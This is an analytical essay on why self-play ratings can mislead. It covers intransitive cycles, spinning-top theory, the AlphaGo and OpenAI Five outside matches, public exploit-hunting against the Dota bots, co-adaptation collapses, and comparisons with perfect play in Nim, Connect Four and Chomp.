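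*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that also ignores copies. It rates a model by how much a player would lose by switching to it from a stable arrangement of choices. On results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four models tied for first because each was better than the others at something. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that a voting method called Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner when copies join. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive results first and drops any that would complete a cycle. In the example, it would drop C's narrow advantage over A and rank A first, whereas Nash averaging gives a three-way tie, even though copies don't change the outcome under either method.

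None of these methods makes up for a missing opponent. Without C in the pool, A beats every other player, so Nash averaging puts all its weight on A, just as it would if A were unbeatable.

### Do the cycles thin out near the top?

There is a serious argument that a developer with a strong system needn't worry much about losing to weaker outsiders. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy share the shape of an upright spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling among players of that strength. At the bottom are the few players that lose to everyone. The middle is wide because middling players have many different styles that counter one another. Near the upper tip, style matters less, and the better player usually wins. If a developer's pool is close to the upper tip, its ranking should predict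 results against outsiders fairly well.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the wide middle exists. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play to a result fixed in advance for that pairing. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including enormous cycles. They calculated that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play such strategies in earnest, so the proof has little bearing on real opponents.

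The narrow tip is a hypothesis with experimental support. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 programs by varying how far ahead a search algorithm looked and which random numbers it used, and they included some programs that tried to lose. They then sorted the programs by *Nash clustering*. The first cluster contains every program with a positive weight in the Nash mixture. They removed those programs, found the mixture for the rest, and repeated this until none remained. A large cluster contains many styles, none of which beats all the others. In the real games they studied, the largest clusters were at middling strength, and clusters shrank among stronger programs. Even on a 3×3 Go board, however, the strongest programs still formed clusters of more than one.

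Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same shape in over a billion records of human games from two chess websites. Cycling was greatest among players rated between about 1300 and 1700 and declined above that range. These results are useful support because the players were people with their own styles rather than variants of a search algorithm. But the best humans are much weaker than the best chess programs, so the data cover only play well below the strength at which a modern self-play system would be tested.

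The hypothesis provides the strongest argument for training against an internal pool. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a pool contains every member of some cluster, any new player that beats the whole pool must belong to a higher cluster. Clusters near a narrow tip are small, so a modest pool could cover one. In their simulations, training with small pools kept cycling, while pools above a critical size nearly always led to the strongest player.

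The proof takes the set of possible players as given, but a developer doesn't know which players its own set leaves out. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so 1,000 programs are a tiny sample. All the programs that came from search algorithms also share a way of choosing moves. Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles may affect learning systems more than people.

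If the hypothesis is right, strong programs from unrelated developers should rarely form cycles with one another, and a weak newcomer should almost never beat a top program. A player that reliably beats a top program but loses to mediocre ones would be evidence against it, and the attack on KataGo by Wang and colleagues produced such a player. A defender can reply that a program with such a weakness was never near the tip, since the tip means close to perfect play. That reply may save the hypothesis, but makes it much less useful to a developer, who would have to rule out such weaknesses before using the hypothesis to conclude that there are none.

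In other games, such as Blotto, where each side divides its forces among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play improves. Defending a language model against many kinds of attack seems at least as similar to Blotto as to Go, because the attacker can choose the kind of attack that the developer has defended against least.

### Looking for cycles in one's own results

A developer with a full table of results can count its cyclic trios in a few lines of code, using a method from *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) that found cycles in human play. The developer makes a matrix with a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 elsewhere, then cubes it. Each number on the diagonal of the result is the number of cyclic trios that include that row's player. Each trio appears three times in the diagonal, once for each player, so the total number of trios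 is the diagonal's sum divided by three.

The count is easy to misread because luck also creates cycles. If three players are equal and chance decides each match, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A round robin among 30 identical programs contains 4,060 trios, so about 1,015 of them would look cyclic.

Ding (2026) faced this problem in *ShuttleArena* when testing checkpoints of a self-play system for simulated badminton against a fixed set of 30, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but he describes the exceptions as possible intransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He is right to be cautious, since 200 rallies leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. One remedy is to count a trio as a cycle only if all three winners score at least 57%. With 30 equal players, this cuts the expected number of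 false cycles from about 1,000 to about 0.2. It also misses real cycles with small winning margins, so it makes sense to replay the borderline trios with fresh games.

Counting trios ignores how strong a cycle is. Hamilton and colleagues propose a measure based on the ladder and cyclic parts, with all gaps in natural log-odds:

(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the ladder part)

The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A, B and C, the measure is 1.68, and any value above 1 means that the cyclic part is larger. In simulations, a close estimate took more than 1,000 games per pair, but a clear indication took far fewer. The measure can also pick up results that don't add up without being cyclic, like the 60%, 60% and 90% case, so when the value is high, it is worth checking that the results contain actual cyclic trios.

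With language models, a cycle may come from the judging instead of the models being judged. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that studies of language models as judges commonly find intransitive verdicts, and more of them when the judge is weaker. Pooling several standards can also produce a cycle, even when each standard is consistent. If one standard ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models the choices of language models in this way and recovers the separate orderings from the pooled answers.

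Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt in several ways and filter out inconsistent patterns of comparison before ranking the models. This is reasonable if the judge caused the inconsistency, but if the models really do have strengths that counter one another, the filter would remove the evidence of it. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) instead gives each cycle a margin, which shows whether it would survive small changes in the scores.

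Finding no cycles is weaker evidence than finding some, because a pool can only reveal a cycle if it contains all the cycle's members. The check is still worth making, since cycles appeared within a single line of systems when Morandin and colleagues trained Go networks on a small board. Marris and colleagues show how a pool can miss a cycle, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the players mix the three moves in different proportions. When they drew a population in which nobody played scissors very often, the cycle disappeared and Paper became the best choice. Their rating method, which is unaffected by adding copies of a player, correctly favoured Paper in that population, but it could not account for the missing players.

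Adding one player can create cycles in any perfectly ranked pool. In a pool of 30 checkpoints where each beats all those ranked below it, no three form a cycle. If an outsider joins that beats the top checkpoint but loses to the other 29, each of those 29 forms a cycle with the outsider and the top checkpoint. The results among the original 30 stay the same.

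## What did the self-play milestones in Go and Dota 2 show?

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota 2 were among the first self-play systems to beat top professionals. Both developers tracked progress by playing new versions against old ones, then tested some of them against outside opponents. OpenAI also invited the public to look for weaknesses in its systems. We can therefore compare the developers' internal results with what outsiders found.

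### Three stones stronger

DeepMind named the early versions of AlphaGo after their human opponents. The ratings below are those it published in 2017.

| Version | Rating | Results against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion (October 2015) |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles (March 2016) |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 60–0 in online games (December 2016 to January 2017), 3–0 against Ke Jie, the world number one (May 2017) |
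| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | None |

Go players have an older measure of the gap in strength between two players, which is the number of extra stones the weaker one needs on the board at the start to make the game even. In May 2017 David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said DeepMind had measured these handicaps between versions. Okun reported from the event in Wuzhen, China, that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

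Silver warned that handicaps between AlphaGo versions did not necessarily convert to human ones. Although AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, Master might not have been able to give him three stones and still win. Professional players suggested this was because AlphaGo tended to play slowly when ahead. A version that starts with three extra stones is ahead from the first move, so it may give its opponent chances to catch up. A human with the same lead might defend it better. The same habit makes AlphaGo's winning margins hard to interpret, including Master's half-point win over Ke Jie the day before Silver's talk.

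A given difference in handicap stones doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in rating, even within the AlphaGo family. Silver put AlphaGo Lee three stones above AlphaGo Fan and Master three stones above AlphaGo Lee, but the gap in published ratings is 595 points in the first case and 1,119 in the second.

### Ten human games

DeepMind's researchers knew that self-play could inflate AlphaGo's ratings. When they presented AlphaGo Lee's rating after the match in Seoul, on a chart that ran up to 4,500, they cautioned that it was based on self-play results. The 2017 *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero rated the same version at 3,739. According to its methods section, the team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to ground the scale in human play, because self-play bias would otherwise have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high.

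These matches served the same purpose as the linking games between the two Go companies, but they included only ten games. A 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points, with a standard error of about 194. A 5–0 score gives only a lower bound, about 34 points at 95% confidence.

The human games also couldn't correct the ratings at the top of the scale. AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, and that gap depends on games between versions of AlphaGo. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a commentary on DeepMind's results, put AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, that gap means a top professional would win fewer than one game in 5,000 against it.

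Master's games against humans are the best outside check on the upper part of the scale. If AlphaGo Zero was 1,500 points above the best humans, Master was about 1,170 points above them and should have lost to them about once in 850 games. Its 60 straight online wins fit that prediction, but at 95% confidence they show only that its lead was at least 515 points. All but one of those games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds per move for much of the game, which probably favoured the computer. Master was clearly far stronger than any professional, but its results against humans can't show whether the gap was 600 points or 1,200.

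### A fault the team knew about

Before the Seoul match, DeepMind had little idea how well its internal results would predict play against Lee Sedol. Team member Chris Maddison told Haikara in a University of Toronto interview that internal tests had given them confidence but that "the true test" was an opponent of Lee's calibre. Silver later recalled that team members each held up fingers to show how many of the five games they expected to win, and that their guesses varied widely.

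Silver himself guessed four because the team had found that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what they called a "delusion", a misjudgement of the position that lasted for tens of moves. Internal work had revealed a serious weakness and roughly how often it occurred. The final score matched his forecast, but five games are weak confirmation. If AlphaGo had an independent 20% chance of losing each game, it would lose exactly one of five about 41% of the time.

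The team still didn't know which positions Lee would find. In the third game, he created a complicated repeating fight of a kind that earlier Go programs had handled badly, and AlphaGo handled it well. In the fourth, his 78th move led to a position that AlphaGo misjudged, and he won. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for bugs. Two days after that loss, the developers still couldn't reliably tell when AlphaGo was wrong. During the fifth game, they were convinced that it was misjudging the position again, but its judgement was right and it won.

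Later training seems to have removed the known delusions. Silver said in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the team had collected 100 positions that produced them. AlphaZero, a later program that learned entirely by self-play, judged all 100 correctly without special training on them. When the team restarted training from new random settings, the program corrected the same errors in roughly the same order.

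The perfect score on the 100 positions is good evidence that self-play can repair mistakes nobody has told the system about. But those positions came from faults the team had already noticed, so the score does not rule out other faults. KataGo, which also learned by self-play, later lost to attackers who searched for new faults.

### A hundred games to none

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training and Master 89–11 after 40 days.

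AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is better evidence than a match between neighbouring checkpoints. AlphaGo Zero was not trained from AlphaGo Lee, so it is less likely to have won by learning one predecessor's habits. AlphaGo Lee also had a known result against a human champion, so the match allows a rough comparison with human play. But the two programs came from the same team and both used a neural network to guide a search over moves, so they may have shared weaknesses that neither could exploit in the other.

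Outsiders had little chance to look for such weaknesses. AlphaGo won 72 games and lost one across the matches in the table, but each human played it only a few times. Ke Jie played Master six times, more than anyone else. None of them could practise against it for a week, compare notes with thousands of other players and then play it again with a planned strategy.

For chess, DeepMind tested AlphaZero against an outside program, Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Critics objected that Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, easy or hard, and too little memory for its hardware.

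### A Dota bot that improved by the day

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI began with the one-on-one version of the game. OpenAI (2018) recalled that its first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but "got confused against humans". OpenAI then randomly varied the health, speed and starting level of the game's units during training, and the agent began to beat people. When a human tester later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the variation and the tester started to lose.

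OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) records the bot's progress by date. The numbers in the table are the players' matchmaking ratings, which Dota uses to pair people of similar strength. About 15% of players were below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 May | A tester rated 1,500 says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | The bot beats that tester |
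| 30 June | It wins most games against a tester rated 3,000 |
| 8 July | It barely gets its first win against a semi-professional rated 7,500 |
| 7 August | It beats three current or former professionals: Blitz 3–0, Pajkatt 2–1 and CC&C 3–0 |
| 9 August | It beats Arteezy, a top player rated 10,000, 10–0 |
| 10 August | It beats Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0 |
| 11 August | It beats Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 |

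The rating OpenAI computed from games between its bots rose almost linearly over the project. Over about two months, the bots also went from beating below-average human players to beating the best in the world. This is a clear case of progress against other bots carrying over to human opponents.

Day-to-day gains are harder to check. The 11 August bot won 60% of its games against the 10 August bot, the same win rate as the Go company's new version. Dendi's two losses can't show whether that improvement mattered against people, because Sumail had already lost 6–0 to the older bot.

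Sumail's games provide a better comparison because he also played the bot from 9 August. OpenAI writes that "he goes 2–1", apparently meaning he won two of the three games. The later bot's internal rating was about three points higher on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. If the two bots had been equally strong, there would have been about an 8% chance that both of Sumail's wins came in those three games. This is weak evidence that a small gain in internal rating made a real difference against a top human.

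### The early magic wand

Pajkatt's one win came from buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, much earlier than players usually do. He baited the bot into a fight and then used the wand to heal himself. OpenAI noted that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played anyone who bought a wand early.

The bots chose their items from a few dozen sets that OpenAI had approved, none of which included an early wand, so no version could buy one or face an opponent that had one. OpenAI had built this blind spot into every version, and more games between them would not have revealed it, however many they played. A professional player found it within three games. OpenAI then added the wand to the list, and the bot beat its next professional opponent 10–0.

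Self-play also produced tricks the developers didn't understand at first. Shortly before the match with Arteezy, the latest bot was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. The team considered going back to an earlier version, then realised the bot was luring other bots into attacking it. Further self-play taught the bots to counter the trick. In the meantime, the team used an older bot for the opening and finished joining the two versions 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. Sumail later pointed out that the bot cast spells out of its opponent's sight, which kept the opponent's wand from charging. OpenAI's team hadn't known the game worked this way.

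### A thousand games by any means possible

The professionals were poor judges of how the Dota 2 bot could be beaten. On 7 August, its three opponents agreed that Sumail would work out how to beat it, but after losing six games, he called it unbeatable.

OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, Dota's annual championship, and invited players to beat it however they could. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

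- Both sides regularly receive computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. A player could repeatedly lure the bot's opposing creeps into a chase around the map until there were dozens of them, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items gave a player a large speed advantage at the start, enough for a quick first kill. One more kill won the game.
- A very skilled player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession.

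Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed the third exploit, although the bot had beaten Arteezy (rated 10,000) and Sumail (rated 8,300). OpenAI described the exploits but did not say how many games the public won, so we know what kinds of weakness the event exposed but not how often ordinary players could exploit them.

OpenAI thought it could fix these problems the same way it had fixed the one with the wand. For the five-player game, it concluded it would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" the system had never seen.

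### OpenAI Five and its 83 reference agents

OpenAI Five, the five-player system, trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) measured its progress by rating each new version in games against members of similar skill from a fixed pool of 83 reference agents. Most of these agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history, and the rest, at the weaker end, came from smaller experiments.

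The OpenAI Five team used a TrueSkill scale on which random play scored 0. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. A gap of about 8.3 points corresponded to an 80% win rate, so the hand-written bot was about 18 such gaps below that version. The team related the scale to human skill by marking the points at which OpenAI Five had begun to beat various human opponents.

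The fixed pool avoided the drift that comes from testing each version only against the one before, but Berner and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the game still inflated the newer agents' ratings. Dota's publisher kept updating the game, and older agents that had trained on earlier editions had to play on the latest one, which the newer agents had trained on.

The matches against experienced players and professional teams are a useful check on the curve:

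| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | A team of Dota commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

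OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the two losses at that event to too little training, remaining bugs and parts of the system that still followed hand-written rules. The company then trained OpenAI Five for much longer. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from the previous August, which would be a lead of about 1,200 points by the Elo formula. According to a footnote, the figure favours the newer version because the older one had trained on an earlier edition of the game. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but 12 straight wins against professional teams leave little doubt that it was large.

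OpenAI Five lost its third game against the human team on 5 August 2018, after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). A bad line-up would handicap any team, so the loss isn't clear evidence of a fault. But it does show how much the first two wins depended on OpenAI Five picking its own heroes.

Playing humans didn't reveal every fault either. Before these matches, OpenAI had found several bugs in the training code of a version that was already beating amateur teams. One bug heavily penalised the system for reaching level 25. Games against humans had not exposed it, and OpenAI remarked that a system could beat good players "while still hiding serious bugs".

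### Opening OpenAI Five to the public

Even after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI said it didn't know how exploitable the system was. From 18 to 21 April 2019, the company let anyone play OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

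OpenAI counted a game as a win if the humans left early, and 3,140 of the wins came this way. Some people left as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes, before the main game had begun. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of games if the abandoned ones are included and 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses) if they are not. The true figure is probably between the two, since most people who left were presumably losing or expected to lose. Either way, OpenAI Five was extremely strong against the people who chose to play it.

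The average doesn't show that one team had found a method for beating OpenAI Five, while most teams found a win hard to repeat. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that it took 459 games for the first human team to win, and that one team went on to win ten, almost a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. GamesBeat's counts of shorter winning streaks don't quite fit these totals.

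ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the human team won its ten games in a row. The players avoided large fights, which were OpenAI Five's strength, and attacked along one of the map's three paths while the bots were elsewhere. They also killed the bots' creeps before they reached the human base, which kept in force a rule that makes buildings much harder to destroy. They used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings, because OpenAI Five handled invisible opponents badly. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its main building once it was exposed, so the humans bought items that did extra damage to buildings and finished the game quickly.

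WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off OpenAI Five's learning during the event, so players could keep using a method that had worked once. They also shared the methods they found. Users of a released product can similarly reuse and share methods that work against it while it stays the same between updates.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had catalogued every weakness but that nobody had found the easy exploits that plague hand-written bots. That seems fair, since only one of about 110 teams won any games. But even a difficult exploit matters if someone can learn it and use it again. The team that did win found its method within a four-day event, although OpenAI Five had by then played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself.

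### A successor that won 98% of its games

After Arena, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch to see how much time the team had saved by modifying OpenAI Five during training instead of restarting after each change. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues report that it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version.

If Elo ratings carried over perfectly, we could combine this result with Arena's. OpenAI Five won about 172 games for each one it lost to the public, and a 98% score means 49 wins for each loss. Multiplying the two gives about 8,400 wins per loss, so Rerun would have lost about one game in the whole event, compared with OpenAI Five's 42.

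There is good reason to doubt that prediction. Brockman said during Arena that the hand-written parts of OpenAI Five were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", although he thought it could learn to deal with invisibility. These parts included the rules for buying items and for controlling the unit that delivered them. Rerun trained in the same final environment, so it presumably had the same rules. It might also have lost to the ten-win team if that team's method depended on those rules, but it might have done much better if the method depended mainly on things that OpenAI Five had not yet learned. The 98% score is consistent with both explanations, and Rerun played no public matches that could have shown which was correct.

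The score is more informative about OpenAI Five. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, Rerun gained at least 0.96 per game on average. A best response to OpenAI Five would do at least as well, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of a possible 1. It was far from perfect play, even though humans had beaten it in fewer than 1% of games. In this case, testing against an internal opponent revealed a weakness that games against thousands of outside teams had not.

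### Were these internal-only tests?

A developer could reasonably cite these projects in defence of internal testing. After OpenAI's systems made large gains in internal ratings, they beat much stronger humans, and later versions of AlphaGo did better against professionals than earlier ones. Someone who saw only the internal ratings would have been right to expect much better results against humans.

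However, people outside the pool had helped shape most of these systems. OpenAI changed how it trained the one-on-one bot after testers beat it, and added the magic wand after Pajkatt beat it too. It trained OpenAI Five with the randomisation it had developed in response to those defeats. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from skilled human games. The internal curves might have been a worse guide to results against humans if the developers had never seen their systems lose to people.

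AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games, so it comes closest to a system developed entirely against itself. It has the highest rating of the four versions and is the only one with no reported match against a professional.

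## Does progress in self-play carry over to outside opponents?

In Go and Dota 2, large gains in self-play came with large gains against people. But those projects reported results against outside opponents at only a handful of points during training. In smaller experiments, researchers can test each stage of training against the same outside opponents, and some have seen those results get worse while the self-play results looked good.

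### How two programs can stay level and get worse

Suppose the Go company trains two copies of its program, P and Q, against each other. Q answers a certain corner move too timidly, so P learns to play that move more often, and its share of the wins rises to 60%. Q's losses then train it to answer more boldly, and P's share returns to 50%. The bolder answer has its own weakness, which P learns to exploit, and so on. Researchers call this mutual adjustment *co-adaptation*.

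After twenty rounds of this, both programs play that corner extremely well but have had little recent practice anywhere else. A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of numbers, so training that improves its play in the corner can damage skills the network no longer uses. An outsider who opens on the other side of the board might find P easier to beat than it would have been twenty rounds earlier.

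P's win rate against Q can't reveal the decline. The score stays near 50% as long as P and Q improve or decline together.

Co-adaptation is not harmful in itself. If P and Q discover corner moves that are good Go in general, those moves will help against any opponent. The danger is that each program learns lessons that work only against the other's habits, and that both miss other practice while learning them.

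### A collapse against a random player

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) recorded such a decline in a small computer game. Two agents move around a 10×10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. An agent can also spend a turn locking its tile so that the opponent can't repaint it. Whoever owns more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two agents against each other and tested one of them against a player that chose its moves at random.

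After 8,000 training games, the agent won 73.5% of its games against the random player. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50% throughout. Two random players split their games evenly, so the agent had become much worse than a random player.

Singh describes the two agents as having reached a Nash equilibrium between narrow strategies, but this can't have been an equilibrium of the whole game. The rules treat both players alike, so an equilibrium strategy would score at least 50% on average against anyone. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, the random player gained about 0.55 per game, so the agent's exploitability was at least that high out of a possible 1. An opponent trained to beat it could have gained more. It seems more likely that each agent had stopped finding improvements against the other, even though there were easy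 ones that neither had tried.

As a remedy, Singh replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. After 12,000 games, the agents won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player, over ten runs with different random starting settings. The win rate ranged from 55.7% in the weakest run to 93.9% in the strongest.

The collapse comes from a single run. If the remedy had no effect, that run would have had a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst of the eleven. But it came 34 points below the next worst, which is hard to explain by luck. A bigger problem is that the random player was both a training opponent and the test opponent. An agent that practises against a random player ought to learn to beat it, and Singh didn't test the agents against a third kind of opponent.

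Another of Singh's runs suggests that the remedy doesn't always work. The agent's training included the same 20% mix, but its inputs were on mismatched scales. After about 8,400 games, it was winning 97–100% of its recent training games, yet it finished with a 12.6% win rate against the random player. A training win rate far above 50% can therefore be just as misleading as one that stays level.

Singh recommends regular tests against a fixed outside player during any self-play training. A random player is about the easiest to run, and a few hundred games against it would have revealed this collapse.

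### Training against others or against oneself

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) varied the training opponents on a larger scale, using Exploding Kittens, a card game in which players lose if they draw an exploding card without a defence. It compared five training recipes, most of which began with the new agent copying existing agents. The agent then trained against a pool of fixed opponents and a growing number of its own earlier versions.

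Recipes A and A-plus differed in only one setting. Recipe A could draw any opponent from the pool, which included 30 fixed opponents, among them a random player and a bot that followed hand-written rules. Recipe A-plus used the same pool but restricted at least 40% of its draws to the fixed opponents. The 20 best agents from all five recipes then competed in a playoff, and each also played four outsiders: the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models.

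| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against the random player | Its win rate against the rule-based bot | Average place in the playoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus (more games against fixed opponents) | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo (copied six versions of one agent) | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D (copied no one) | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo (copied six versions of another agent) | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
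| A (baseline) | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outside opponents but nearly worst against the other trained agents. Across the 20 finalists, an agent's rank in the playoff was almost unrelated to its rank against the language models (correlation −0.12).

Self-play still seems to have taught the agents something of general use. Every finalist won at least 82% of its games against the language models. Recipe D's agents started from random play and spent only about 3% of their late training games on their one fixed opponent, yet they won nearly 88%. The finalists were also the best 20 of 50 and fairly close in strength, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. A developer that released the playoff champion would have done well, because the champion beat the language models 92.2% of the time, nearly matching the best A-plus agents at 92.8%. The runner-up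 won 86.5%.

Ananda Kumar suggests that A-plus learned to handle unfamiliar play because its fixed opponents played so differently from one another. But the random player and the rule-based bot were in A-plus's training pool, so only the language models were new to it. All four outside opponents were also weak. Qwen3-30B, one of the language models, won only half its games against the random player. A-plus may have learned mainly to punish weak play, and a match against a strong outsider would help to separate the two explanations. Each recipe also had only one random seed, and all three of A-plus's finalists were checkpoints from the same run.

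In 26 of the 190 pairs among the 20 highest-rated agents, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. If the ratings had put every pair in the right order, chance would have produced at most about five such results. The agents also formed cycles in 15% of trios, but this is weak evidence by itself because chance would produce even more cycles among equally strong agents.

### One method, two opposite results

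An agent can co-adapt even if its neural network never changes. In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied TactiCrafter, a system that controls a team of two players in Minecraft. Between games, it uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write notes about its tactics, how the game works and its opponents' habits, and it learns by revising these notes.

Schipper and colleagues had TactiCrafter play 20 games in a row against a copy of itself in each of two contests. After every five games, they tested it against scripted opponents. In Mushroom War, where each team harvests mushrooms in its own area, it went from 8 points behind these opponents to 1.8 points behind after 15 games of self-play. In Dash & Dine, where teams compete for ingredients and cook meals, it went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games.

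Their explanation is that a team's best plan in Mushroom War hardly depends on the opponent, so the efficiency the team gains from practice helps against anyone. In Dash & Dine, the opponent affects which ingredients are available, so notes on how to beat one's own copy can be bad advice against someone else.

This is plausible, but another of their experiments fits it only partly. TactiCrafter played five games against one scripted opponent and then a sixth against either the same opponent or a different one. In Dash & Dine, its average result was 4.8 points worse against a different opponent, and its win rate fell from 60% to 44%. In Mushroom War, its win rate didn't change, but its average result was 4 points worse. If the opponent hardly mattered in Mushroom War, the drop in points should have been much smaller there. Schipper and colleagues also repeated the self-play experiment only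 three times, so each of its averages comes from about 15 two-minute games.

### Checking against perfect play

Results against an outside opponent still depend on which opponent the researchers chose. In a few games, mathematicians have worked out perfect play, so researchers can compare a program with that instead.

Nim is one such game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column of digits. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5 (001, 011 and 101), all three columns are odd, and the winning move is to reduce the heap of 5 to 2 (010), which makes them all even.

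In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained programs on Nim with AlphaZero's self-play method. They rated each new version by playing it against all its predecessors, and separately compared its neural network's outputs with the known answers.

| Number of heaps | Internal rating | Network's accuracy at telling winning positions from losing ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rises quickly | 90% |
| 6 | Rises more slowly | Just over 60% |
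| 7 | Rises, then stalls after about 420 rounds of training | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the network was also hardly better than chance at picking the best move, even though the program's rating had risen against its own predecessors. One possible reason is that the programs looked ahead during rated games, and a search can find the win when few counters are left. A program can also memorise the positions that usually arise in games between similar versions. Zhou and Riis drew their seven-heap test positions at random, so the test probably included many that rarely came up in the program's own games.

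A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the usual starting position, while an "expert" finds the best move in every legal position. A rising rating in games against its own versions doesn't establish that a system is either.

Nim is particularly hard for neural networks. Removing a single counter can change who is winning, and if one heap is hidden, the others provide no information about who is ahead. Half of a Go board usually provides some, so it would be wrong to infer from Nim that a highly rated Go program evaluates positions no better than chance.

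Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, made a similar check in Connect Four and in Chomp, where players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid and try not to eat the poisoned corner. They compared the moves in 60 self-play games per setting with those of an exact solver. The program's moves matched perfect play 78.5% of the time in Connect Four, and 60.9% and 47.4% of the time on two Chomp boards. Every one of the 180 games contained at least one mistake. Some of the Connect Four mismatches may have been slower wins rather than blunders, because the solver's scores favour fast wins.

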